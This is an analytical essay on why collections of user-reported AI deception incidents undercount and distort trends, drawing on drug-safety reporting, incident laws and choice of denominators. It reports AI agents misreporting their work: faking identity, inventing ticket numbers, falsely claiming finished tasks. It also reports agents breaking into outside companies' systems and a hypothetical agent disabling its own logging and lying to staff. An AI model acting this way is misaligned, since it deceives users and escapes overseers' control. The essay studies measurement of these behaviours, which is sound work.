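An AI deception appears in a collection only if someone recognizes it and discloses it, the collectors find the disclosure, and the case falls within their scope. The earlier formula combined the last two conditions in c, the chance of capture.

People can take a long time to recognize deception. In one of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, an agent running on Kimi, a Chinese model, failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours before confessing. In another, the chatbot Grok deceived a user for months by describing nonexistent review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that were supposedly handling the user's edits to the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. A collection of incidents compiled during either episode would not have included it.

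The researchers found no clear case of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning differs from the process that produced its answer. They suggest that such cases may be too subtle for users to notice. The absence of unfaithful reasoning from the collection is therefore very weak evidence that it is rare.

Disclosure is hardest for people who use AI at work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that professional developers may be unable or unwilling to share transcripts because of confidentiality. Confidentiality is probably a bigger obstacle to reporting for AI than for drugs. A patient can describe a rash without revealing much about anyone else, but the Observatory collects only posts with an image or a shared chat, and a screenshot of a coding agent at work may show an employer's code. The companies that build or use AI systems also disclose little. The AI Incident Database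 began tagging these companies' public responses in 2023, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that only 5.8% of new incidents since then have one.

Whether a report is found depends on where the collectors look. X users tend to be technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so the Observatory is likely to pick up too many reports about coding agents and too few about chatbots in homes, schools, hospitals and government offices. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding Reddit and GitHub, though GitHub would bring in still more programmers.

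Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that collections built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. Keyword searches are also limited by language, since they find only posts that contain their keywords. Coverage also depends heavily on a few diligent contributors. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports to the AI Incident Database, while most contributors had submitted one, and that the top contributors were current or former editors.

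Scope rules can exclude cases that collectors have found and believed. Suppose an agent says it has read all 40 documents in a folder when it has read only six, and its summary happens to be adequate. The user was deceived, but the AI Incident Database's editors could reasonably leave the case out because it involved no harm or near harm.

### Successful deception and the missing reports

A skillful lie is harder to notice than a clumsy one, unlike a rash, which is easier to notice when it is severe. Collections of user reports will therefore overrepresent deceptions that failed or succeeded only for a while.

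An invented example illustrates how large the distortion could be. Suppose AI agents falsely claim to have saved a file as often as they falsely claim to have read every document in a folder. Users discover the first falsehood when they try to open the file, but hardly anyone checks the second.

| | False claims about files | False claims about reading |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100,000 | 100,000 |
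| Share that users recognize | 80% | 5% |
| Recognized events | 80,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of those that users report | 1% | 0.5% |
| Reports | 800 | 25 |
| Events behind each report | 125 | 4,000 |

The two behaviors are equally common, but users report the one involving missing files 32 times as often. They are 16 times as likely to recognize it, and twice as likely to report it once they do. Anyone who read the 825 reports would find that 97% were about files and might conclude that agents are bad at lying.

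To cancel out the difference in recognition, users who discovered a false claim about reading would have to report it 16 times as often as users who discovered a missing file, which seems unlikely for something so dull. Users who uncover a subtle deception may be keener to post about it if it is a spectacular fraud, because that makes a better story. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their own collection to favor behavior dramatic enough to motivate a public report.

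Multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor doesn't correct for all this, because the share of deceptions that people report depends on which kinds are common. In the example there were 200,000 deceptions and 825 reports, or about 242 deceptions per report. Suppose that over the next year developers halve the false claims about files, while false claims about reading rise to 250,000. Total deceptions rise to 300,000, but reports fall to about 463, because the kind of deception that people notice has become rarer. Multiplying 463 by 242 gives roughly 112,000, little more than a third of the true total, so deception would appear to have fallen sharply when it had risen by half.

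Multiplying the number of reports by a fixed figure to estimate the true total works only if the mix of behaviors stays the same, and so do the chances that each behavior is recognized, disclosed and captured in the data. If those chances differ between kinds of deception, each kind needs its own multiplier. Miller and colleagues could calculate a separate figure for each vaccine reaction because they had health records to compare the reports with. User reports of AI deception come with no such records. Statisticians can sometimes estimate missing cases from the overlap between several lists, but a deception that no user recognizes will be missing from every list of user reports.

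### What the laws require

Governments can require reports that people don't volunteer. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main AI reporting laws as narrow and fragmented. The table shows the status of these laws in May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | Yes |
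| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Not yet; scheduled for August 2026, but the Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No, it starts in 2027 |

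The European law has the widest reach, since it covers some organizations that merely use AI systems. Mengesha and colleagues criticize its definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious. An AI agent's lie about some saved files would be very unlikely to qualify as a serious incident. Reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

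*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. Neither requirement is aimed at deception by the AI.

California's law is the one that mentions deception directly. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The deception must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

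These conditions exclude nearly everything in the public collections. The victim has to be the developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count, however often it happens. None of the eight incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list as strategic deception involved a model deceiving its own developer. The clause would more plausibly cover an agent at an AI company that turned off logging of its own actions and then told staff the logs were complete, if the episode also pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe.

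California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The state must also set up a way for the public to report. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts the maximum penalty at $1,000,000 per violation. Outsiders will learn fairly little from the reports, because the state will publish only an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. We would learn almost nothing about everyday deception of users even from a perfect record of these incidents.

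### The case for a broader duty

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue for a government system that collects reports of harmful AI events from companies and users, mainly because developers know much more about the risks of their products than regulators do. They would make reporting mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary, because a broad or vague duty could discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports.

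Some evidence suggests that legal duties to report work. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. They also cite research on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Under these laws, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful.

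The vaccine data weakly support the same conclusion. After the 2009 swine flu vaccine, VAERS received reports of 55% of Guillain-Barré cases among military men aged 17 to 44, compared with 15% among civilian men of the same age. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's policy on reporting to VAERS may explain the difference. But there were only five military reports and eight civilian ones, so a few more or fewer would change the comparison a lot.

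A legal duty to report would also weaken one of the excuses that García-Abeijon and colleagues found, that reporting is somebody else's job. It would do less about ignorance and lethargy, which appeared in more than four times as many studies.

Companies can also find ways around a duty to report. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. When US rules on car defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. A duty to report deception would be even easier to avoid, because a company could call almost any false statement by its model a hallucination, and as the previous section showed, an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

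Wei and Heim doubt that mandates are enough on their own, because mandates usually apply to serious harm. They cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses are up to 300 times as common. Most deceptions by an AI agent would be near misses at worst. Voluntary schemes could collect reports of them if people trusted the schemes. The best-known success is in aviation. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has received more than two million reports since 1975. It removes names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. A railroad scheme modeled on this one attracted only 23 of 800 companies. Wei and Heim think that AI developers, who compete fiercely and guard their technical details, might stay away too.

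A broader duty to report could draw on the complaints users make to companies. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If people who use AI behave similarly, most of their complaints about deception go to the company whose product they were using. A law could require companies to pass on those complaints, or at least count them, without asking users to do anything new.

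### A duty covers only what someone has noticed

The strongest reason to doubt that a legal duty would fix underreporting comes from the vaccine scheme, which already has one. A 1986 law requires healthcare providers and manufacturers to report specific reactions, according to VAERS's published database information. The West Virginia Office of Epidemiology and Prevention Services' *Reportable Events Table*, which sets out what the law covers, includes anaphylaxis, a sudden and frightening reaction that usually brings the patient to a doctor. Yet for six of the seven vaccines that Miller and colleagues studied, VAERS captured between 13% and 27% of anaphylaxis cases.

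Manufacturers have a wider duty and must report every adverse event "made known to them". That limit is reasonable, since nobody can report what they don't know. California's deadline for AI developers has the same limit, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The limit matters little for obvious events, such as the collisions that California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report, but it matters a great deal for lies, which a developer may not notice.

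Even under the best possible law, most deceptions in the invented example would go unreported. If everyone, including ordinary users, had to report every deception they recognized, and everyone obeyed, reports would rise from 825 to 85,000. But 115,000 of the 200,000 deceptions would still be missing, and claims about files would still outnumber claims about reading by 16 to 1. None of the laws in the table puts any duty on ordinary users.

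Gailmard and colleagues define adverse-event reporting as passive monitoring, so their proposal would not show how common deception is. It could still reveal serious incidents that companies know about but have not disclosed, which posts on X cannot do. Regulators would also learn about new kinds of failure sooner.

A duty to report could make things worse if it were the only requirement. A company that monitors its models closely will find more deception, and so have more to report and explain to regulators and journalists, while a company that hardly looks can honestly report nothing. METR's catalogue, with its many entries from Anthropic, already shows a version of this problem. The EU's rules partly address it. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Act and its accompanying code of practice also require providers of high-risk systems and systemic-risk models to collect and analyze data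 on how their products perform after release. Neither document specifies how to do the analysis, so two companies could both comply even if one searched far harder for deception than the other.

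## Can publicity produce a surge in reports?

Publicity can multiply the number of reports about a drug even when the drug is doing no more harm than before. Pergolide, a medicine for Parkinson's disease, can damage heart valves. France's national database of side effects had no reports of valve disease in people taking pergolide before a safety alert drew attention to the problem, and it received 63 afterward.

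Five of those 63 cases had occurred before the alert, when the count was still zero. Nobody reported them until the alert linked the illness to the drug. Late reports like these are one form of notoriety bias. Another occurs when doctors start looking for a reaction because they have just read about it.

### Four French safety alerts

French reports also rose after three other alerts.

| Reaction and drug | Reports before the alert | Reports after |
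|---|---|---|
| Valve disease with pergolide | 0 | 63 |
| Rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) with statins other than cerivastatin | 25 | 63 |
| Stroke with atypical antipsychotics | 1 | 16 |
| Tuberculosis with infliximab, an arthritis drug | 2 | 7 |

The statin figures leave out cerivastatin, the drug that caused the scare. Bayer withdrew it in August 2001, and the French database then received about 280 reports involving it. Patients had stopped taking cerivastatin by then, so most of these reports presumably described reactions that had already happened. A monthly plot of the reports would make the drug look most dangerous just after Bayer withdrew it.

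Reports about other statins also more than doubled, although the news was about a different product. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls this a "ripple effect". It adds that reports can surge after publicity about a link not yet established, as happened with heart failure and the diabetes drugs called DPP-4 inhibitors.

Notoriety bias may not explain every rise in the table. Reports can also rise because more people are taking a drug, and the infliximab numbers are tiny. Infliximab was also the only one of the four drugs whose reporting ratio, which compares a drug with others, fell after the alert.

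According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses*, notoriety bias was common in the past, but the latest studies suggest it matters less than once thought for detecting new side effects. Even so, the number of reports can jump, as it clearly did for pergolide. But bad news doesn't necessarily cause the surge that follows it.

Reports can also surge without a scare. In the Weber effect, reports climb immediately after a drug goes on sale and then decline, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*. Attempts to reproduce this pattern with other drugs have failed, so it should be checked rather than assumed. If it held for AI, it would matter a lot, because companies release new models every few weeks. A month with several launches would then produce more reports even if the new models were no worse than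 the old ones.

Changes in reporting rules can have a similar effect. In *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues (2021) found that German reports about children almost doubled between 2017 and 2018. Most of the increase came from reports of non-serious reactions, which rose 3.7 times. The number of children in Germany had fallen since 2000, and prescriptions per insured child had grown only slightly since 2004. Leitzen and colleagues suggest changes in reporting obligations as one explanation. Most reports also arrived by a different route in 2018, when the two German regulators forwarded only 25.7% of them, compared with 85.9% up to the end of 2017.

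### When publicity uncovers real cases

Notoriety bias can produce genuine reports, as it did with the five early pergolide cases, which were reported late. Publicity made the count more complete, but the count could no longer show whether valve disease was becoming more common, because doctors reporting after the alert had information that doctors reporting before it lacked.

The same thing happened with AI in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had got into the live systems of outside organizations. The earliest dated from April, and reviewing past runs was enough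 to bring all three to light in July.

More searches followed. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. A chart of known incidents by date of disclosure would show a large spike that autumn. Much of it would reflect when people searched, and the behavior itself could have been rising, falling or steady.

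Publicity is most useful when the people it reaches have records to check. A company can search its logs, and a user who still has an agent's transcript can reread a suspicious claim. Someone who only remembers that a chatbot once seemed evasive has nothing to check, and news about lying AI may change what they remember. The Observatory requires a screenshot or a shared chat, which keeps out most reports based only on memory. The timing problem remains, because someone can take a genuine screenshot in March and not share it until July.

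### From 65 incidents to 319

The Loss of Control Observatory's best-known finding is a rise in the number of incidents it identified. Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 65 incidents in the 32 days from 12 October to 12 November 2025, and 319, or 4.9 times as many, in the 32 days from 9 February to 12 March 2026.

Most of the growth came late in the study. The 88 days between the two periods account for the other 314 incidents, or 3.6 a day, so the daily rate nearly tripled between the middle of the study and its end. In February, the agent MJ Rathbun attacked the matplotlib maintainer, and the story spread widely. Of the new models that the researchers list as coinciding with the rise, five came out in February or March and none in October.

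The increase was not random variation. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every day in the first period with every day in the last. The later day had more incidents in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs (32 × 32), counting a tie as half. But real change and publicity would both produce a result like that, so the tiny p-value (about five in a trillion) isn't evidence for one over the other.

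To help with the cause, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the incidents with two larger series.

| Series | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed pre-screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

If the incident count had grown only because more people were complaining about AI on X, or because talk of scheming had become fashionable, it should have grown at about the same pace as the numbers of pre-screened posts and negative posts. But incidents per pre-screened post rose by a factor of 2.9, and incidents per negative post by a factor of 3.9 if calculated from the totals (the researchers give 4.2 and 3.51, depending on the calculation). A general increase in chatter therefore can't account for the whole rise.

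But publicity can change what people post without changing the overall volume of discussion. Only about one pre-screened post in 500 led to an incident in the first period, and one in 170 in the last. The number of incidents grew by 254, while pre-screened posts grew by 22,290. If a viral story had persuaded 254 more people to find and post a transcript, their posts would make up about 1% of the growth in pre-screened posts, too little to notice in the comparison series.

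All the pre-screened posts had an image or a link to a chat, so a growing habit of attaching pictures would have shown up in the second series, which is a point in the researchers' favor. But that series would not have shown people getting better at choosing what to capture. Someone who has seen a viral post about an agent faking its test results knows to capture both the claim and the log that contradicts it. A few months earlier, the same person might have posted a screenshot of the agent's apology with an angry caption, and the classifier would have given it a 3.

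A viral story can also affect several steps at once. It helps people recognize deception (r in the earlier formula), makes them think others will care about it (s), and spreads the words that the collectors search for (c). If each of these chances rose by 70%, the count would be 4.9 times as high (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7) without any change in the AI systems. Nobody has shown that this happened, and 70% is a large increase to expect at all three steps in four months. Wider use of agents could also have caused some of the growth.

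Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this, writing that the extra incidents may reflect more attention to high-quality evidence and that their method cannot "reliably track changes in propensity over time". The comparison series only weakly support their claim that scheming behavior is increasing. This doesn't undermine their claim that conventional collections miss most of these incidents, because that claim doesn't depend on the trend.

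A better comparison would use posts that show clear evidence of something other than deception. The Observatory's classifier gives ordinary errors a score of 1, and many of those posts presumably include a good transcript. If transcripts of ordinary errors also rose almost fivefold, people had become more willing to post evidence in general. If they rose only 1.3 times, that explanation would look much weaker, although interest in deception specifically could still have surged.

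### Many posts about one event

A viral incident can also raise a count when many people post about it and the collectors count it more than once. Of the 895 posts that scored 5 or higher, 197 (22%) were duplicates.

Some duplicates probably remain, but they are a poor explanation for the trend. For the last period to have had no more real incidents than the first, 254 of its 319 would have to be duplicates that both the software and the researchers missed. That is more than they caught in the whole five months. The researchers also checked 14 viral incidents by hand, and viral incidents are the most likely to leave duplicates.

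The software can also merge separate incidents by mistake. If Claude deletes the files of two unrelated users in the same month and both describe it in similar language, the software may record only one incident. Mistakes like this become more common as the number of reports grows, so the count for the busy final period could be too low.

A viral post also prompts strangers to report their own experiences, and merging duplicates can't remove that effect. If 50 people read about an agent that deleted a database and then post about 50 other deletions, collectors are right to count 50 separate incidents. But if those people would otherwise have said nothing, their reports are also evidence of notoriety bias.

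### The July 2026 record

The July count that put the Observatory in the news in late August 2026 was almost twice June's, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives the exact July count as 306, an increase of 93.67%, which implies 158 incidents in June. It was published by Daily News, an obscure website, but its numbers fit the rounder ones reported elsewhere.

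July had 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the previous winter, when the Observatory's own researchers found 319 incidents in 32 days, or 10.0 a day. The News International nevertheless wrote of AI models deceiving users "at record pace" in July, and the OECD monitor's entry calls it a "record surge".

The most likely explanation is that the 319 incidents in the winter period, which ran from 9 February to 12 March, were split between two calendar months. If they were spread evenly, about 199 fell in February and 120 in March. February's total would then be below 306 unless its first eight days were busier than the days that followed. March's total would be below 306 if its remaining 19 days averaged fewer than 9.8 incidents a day, slightly below the earlier pace. July could therefore be the highest calendar month on record without being busier than the end of winter.

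According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), published on 8 September, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which runs the Observatory, said the last two months had been the highest so far. If those months were July and August, the statement fits the calendar explanation. If they were June and July, it contradicts the published numbers. February and March could then have had no more than June's 158 incidents each, or 316 together, but the winter period alone had 319.

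The Observatory could also have changed its method or revised its earlier counts, for example by finding more duplicates among the 319. One hint of this is that Shaffer Shane and colleagues' data begin on 12 October 2025, whereas Eastern Eye and The News International both say that monitoring began in November. The press may have been imprecise, though. Eastern Eye's definition of an incident matches the researchers', so there is no sign that the Observatory began counting something different. A monthly series, recalculated from the start with one method, would resolve whether such changes affected the figures.

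In either case, July's count was "nearly double" June's in large part because June was low. If the Observatory's total of 1,664 incidents for 2026 runs to the end of July, then January to May had 1,200 incidents, or 240 a month. June was 34% below that average and July was 28% above it. (If the total includes some of August, the average for the earlier months was lower and July stands out more.) On these figures, July's count is still high, but it looks like a return to the level of late winter after a lull rather than part of a monthly doubling.

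The severity of the incidents counts against publicity as the whole explanation. Eastern Eye reported that, according to the Observatory, a growing share involved more severe deception or misalignment. If people had only become more willing to report, the added cases should be mostly minor, as with the German children's reports in 2018. A growing share of serious cases looks more like a change in what agents were doing, or in how much access people gave them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because dramatic stories over the summer could also have encouraged people to post their most dramatic experiences and not report small lies.

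### What was in the news that summer

July was also an extraordinary month for news about AI agents. Most of the dates below come from IST.

| Date in 2026 | News |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an autonomous agent broke into its systems |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI publishes its account, and the two companies attribute the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a timeline of about 17,600 actions by the agent |
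| Late July | Anthropic reviews its old test runs and finds three break-ins involving Claude |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests |
| 5 August | OpenAI says that its agents collaborated while planning the Hugging Face attack in early May |
| Late August | Newspapers report the Observatory's July count |

The monthly total doesn't show whether these stories caused the July surge. The first one appeared halfway through the month, and the extra incidents may have come before it.

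Daily counts could show whether publicity about the Hugging Face affair caused July's surge in recorded incidents. At June's rate, July would have had about 163 incidents, so 143 were extra. If publicity caused all of them, they would have to fall in the 16 days from 16 July, raising the rate from about 5 a day to about 14. If the surge began only when OpenAI's models were named on 21 July, the last 11 days would need about 18 a day. Either jump would be obvious on a chart. If the Observatory was already recording 10 a day in the first week of July, the Hugging Face story could not have caused that increase.

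The news coverage continued into August. If publicity was the main cause of the surge, August should have had even more reported incidents than July, and the number should have fallen once the coverage faded. Real growth could also produce a high August count, so InternetUA's report of two record months can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Many of the people who post these incidents probably saw the coverage. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the year's cases after using AI in their work, and developers are more likely than most people to follow news about OpenAI and Anthropic. That could make the Observatory more sensitive to publicity than a drug scheme that receives reports from all kinds of patients.

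The laboratory incidents should not have entered the count directly, because the Observatory excludes experiments, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that its classifier does this imperfectly. News coverage still mixed laboratory incidents with user reports. The News International lists OpenAI's agents and the AI Security Institute's tests alongside the Observatory's user reports. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD monitor's entry describes the harms as "direct and significant" and says they included injury to people through cyberattacks, although the Observatory had stressed that most of its incidents caused no significant harm. Readers who learned about the July count from such coverage might well be more suspicious the next time an agent did something odd.

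### Separating publicity from real change

The simplest test is to record both when each event happened and when someone reported it. With pergolide, this showed that five cases predated the alert. Leitzen and colleagues note that the two dates can differ in drug reports, but they had to use the date the database received each report. For AI, many transcripts and log files include a time, and collectors could ask the poster for it when it is missing.

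If most of the extra July reports described things that had happened in the spring, publicity would be the obvious explanation. OpenAI's agents were planning the Hugging Face attack in early May, for example, but the public didn't hear about it until mid-July. Counting cases by the date of the event would put them in the correct month. But recent months always look too quiet at first, because some of their events haven't been noticed yet, so analysts have to wait before comparing them with earlier months.

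This test identifies only old events. It misses the effect of publicity when a user reads about lying agents on Tuesday, checks an agent's work more carefully on Wednesday and finds a new false claim that they would have overlooked a week earlier.

Reports of behaviors that the news did not mention can help show whether publicity caused a surge. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* examines reports that linked hydroxychloroquine to pemphigus, a blistering skin disease. The drug was constantly in the news during the pandemic, which could have encouraged reports of all kinds. But only one case report, from 2006, had connected it with pemphigus before the pandemic, so news coverage would have led few people to expect pemphigus and report it.

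The news in July 2026 was mainly about agents breaking out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and had little to do with false claims of finished work. If reports of false claims rose as fast as reports of agents getting around restrictions, the break-in stories are less likely to have caused the increase. They still could have, because users who have become suspicious of agents in general may check everything more carefully.

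Collectors can also compare models named in the news with models that weren't. Stories that summer named GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If publicity caused the surge, reports about these models should have risen faster than reports about others, such as Gemini or Grok. But a real change in the named models would produce the same pattern, and publicity about one product can also increase reports about its competitors, as it did with statins.

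The two comparisons are stronger in combination. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | June reports | July reports | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named models, behavior in the news | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| Named models, other behavior | 40 | 48 | 1.2 times |
| Other models, behavior in the news | 20 | 28 | 1.4 times |
| Other models, other behavior | 40 | 42 | 1.05 times |

Here the increase is concentrated in the models and behavior in the news, which points to publicity. If the named models had become more deceptive in general, the second row should have risen about as much as the first. If all four rows had doubled, neither explanation alone would fit well, and a general rise in the use of agents would be worth checking. This test would wrongly point to publicity if a new model had become more prone to only the behavior in the headlines. That is plausible, because bad behavior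 is often what puts a model in the headlines.

*Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, which concerns antidepressants in young people, points out that people report striking events more readily than inconspicuous ones, and that their willingness to report can change after a safety announcement. Reports therefore work best for comparing behaviors that are about equally noticeable. They are poorly suited to comparing an agent that deletes a folder with one that exaggerates how carefully it read a folder, because the deletion is easier to notice.

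The most convincing evidence of real change doesn't depend on reports. In its July account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that the weakness in its test environment was not new, and that earlier models had run into the same obstacle and given up, while newer ones found a way through. This is only one obstacle in one company's tests, and it concerns persistence and hacking skill more than deception. But it compares older and newer models in much the same situation, and press coverage could not have changed the result.

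## What should the reports be divided by?

Even if publicity had no effect and every deceptive act reached the Loss of Control Observatory, a doubling of its count might only mean that people used AI twice as much. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that nobody can interpret a count of harms without knowing how often those harms could have occurred.

Dividing by exposure is the obvious remedy, but someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity for harm. Santoro's hardest case is AI in hospitals, where one could divide harms by the number of outputs a model produces, whether or not anyone reads them, by the number of decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation, or by the number of patient encounters in which an AI system was active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms give a much lower rate per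 output than per encounter.

### Six denominators for deception

Reports of AI deception can be divided by at least as many things. In the invented example below, two models sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't, and investigators know about every case in one month. People mostly chat with Model A and sometimes give it a short task. Model B is a coding agent that gets long, difficult jobs. Model A made 4,000 such claims and Model B made 3,000.

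| Unit | Model A | Model B | A's deceptions per 1,000 | B's deceptions per 1,000 | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 4 | 30 | B |
| Conversations | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.4 | 1.5 | B |
| Messages | 50,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 | B |
| Agent tasks | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Tool actions | 10,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 0.4 | 0.06 | A |
| Situations where deceiving would pay | 40,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 30 | A |

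A tool action is a single step, such as running a command or opening a file. The last row counts tasks in which the agent had failed at something and a false claim of success would probably have satisfied the user.

Model A looks worse on the raw count, better on the next four measures, and worse again on the last two. The rate per task explains the final reversal, because it is the product of two shares:

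**Deceptions per task = share of tasks where deceiving would pay × share of those in which the model deceives**

Model A makes false claims on 0.2% of tasks (2% × 10%), and Model B on 0.3% (10% × 3%). Model B's rate is higher because its users give it harder work, even though it deceives far less often when it has something to gain.

Companies often publish user numbers, which makes users the easiest denominator to find. But someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who runs agents all day. A rate of four deceptions per 1,000 users also doesn't mean that four in 1,000 users were deceived, since one person may have been deceived several times.

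Dividing by conversations or messages raises a different problem, because the deception must be counted in the same unit. The Kimi agent that pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours could count as one deceptive conversation or as many deceptive messages.

Dividing reports by the number of tasks suits a customer who is deciding whether to hand over a job, provided the jobs are alike. But renaming a file and building an app each count as one task. Dividing by the number of tool actions accounts better for the length of a job, but it gives a lower rate to agents that split their work into smaller steps. An agent that made the same edits in ten steps instead of one would have a tenth of the deceptions per action without being any more honest.

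Dividing by the number of situations where deception would help a model comes closest to measuring its propensity to deceive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that nobody can estimate propensity without also counting the times a model had a chance to scheme and didn't take it. Those times are very hard to count, because someone would have to examine ordinary tasks in which nothing went wrong and judge whether a lie would have helped, and two reviewers could easily disagree. The measure can also make a weak model look better than it should. An agent that fails constantly has many failures to hide, so it can mislead a lot of users while deceiving in only a small share of the situations where it could.

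The right unit therefore depends on the question. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that requires analysts to state their choice: among a stated group with a stated opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per period? For deception, the question might be, "Among coding tasks that an agent failed to finish, in how many per month did it falsely report success?" Dividing the same false reports by all the coding tasks users gave the agent, including those it finished, would give a lower rate.

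### Popularity and type of use

Incident counts for individual models mostly reflect how many people use them and for what. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, cites figures from Ramp, an expense-management company, on what businesses pay for AI chatbots. Anthropic's share of invoices rose from just over 10% to more than 60% in the year to February 2026, while OpenAI's fell from almost 90% to about 35%. If incidents had followed those shares, OpenAI would have gone from about nine times as many incidents as Anthropic to about 40% fewer, even if neither company's models had become more or less honest.

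The type of use matters because a model can lie about saving a file only if someone has asked it to save one. Eastern Eye reported that software developers posted most of the Observatory's 2026 cases, so a model popular with programmers will get more reports than an equally deceptive one used for recipes.

Correcting for popularity requires measuring it, which is hard for coding agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of these agents. OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests (proposed changes that await review) but barely appeared among commits (changes saved to a project's history). Anthropic's Claude Code showed the opposite pattern. In the data to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code and 843 by Codex.

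If each agent had 100 reported deceptions, Codex would look about 1,000 times as deceptive as Claude Code per commit, but Claude Code would look worse per pull request. Most adoption studies look for agents by searching for their account names, but that search finds only 28,154 of Claude Code's commits, or 3.3%. Dividing by that number would make Claude Code's rate per commit 30 times too high.

### A test on self-driving cars

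Santoro thinks the denominator problem largely disappears in only one field of AI, self-driving cars, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. This makes self-driving cars a good test of whether counts based on news reports follow real events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database with California's official records. The incidents date from July 2014 to February 2025 and are based on 565 reports. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, or face penalties.

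The comparison covers only the months for which both records exist. The paper gives this period as January 2019 to February 2025, or 85 months, although those dates span 74. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, which means a linear fit to one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other.

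Late news coverage could have caused this mismatch, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a two-month delay, was only 0.199, and none of the shifted correlations was statistically significant.

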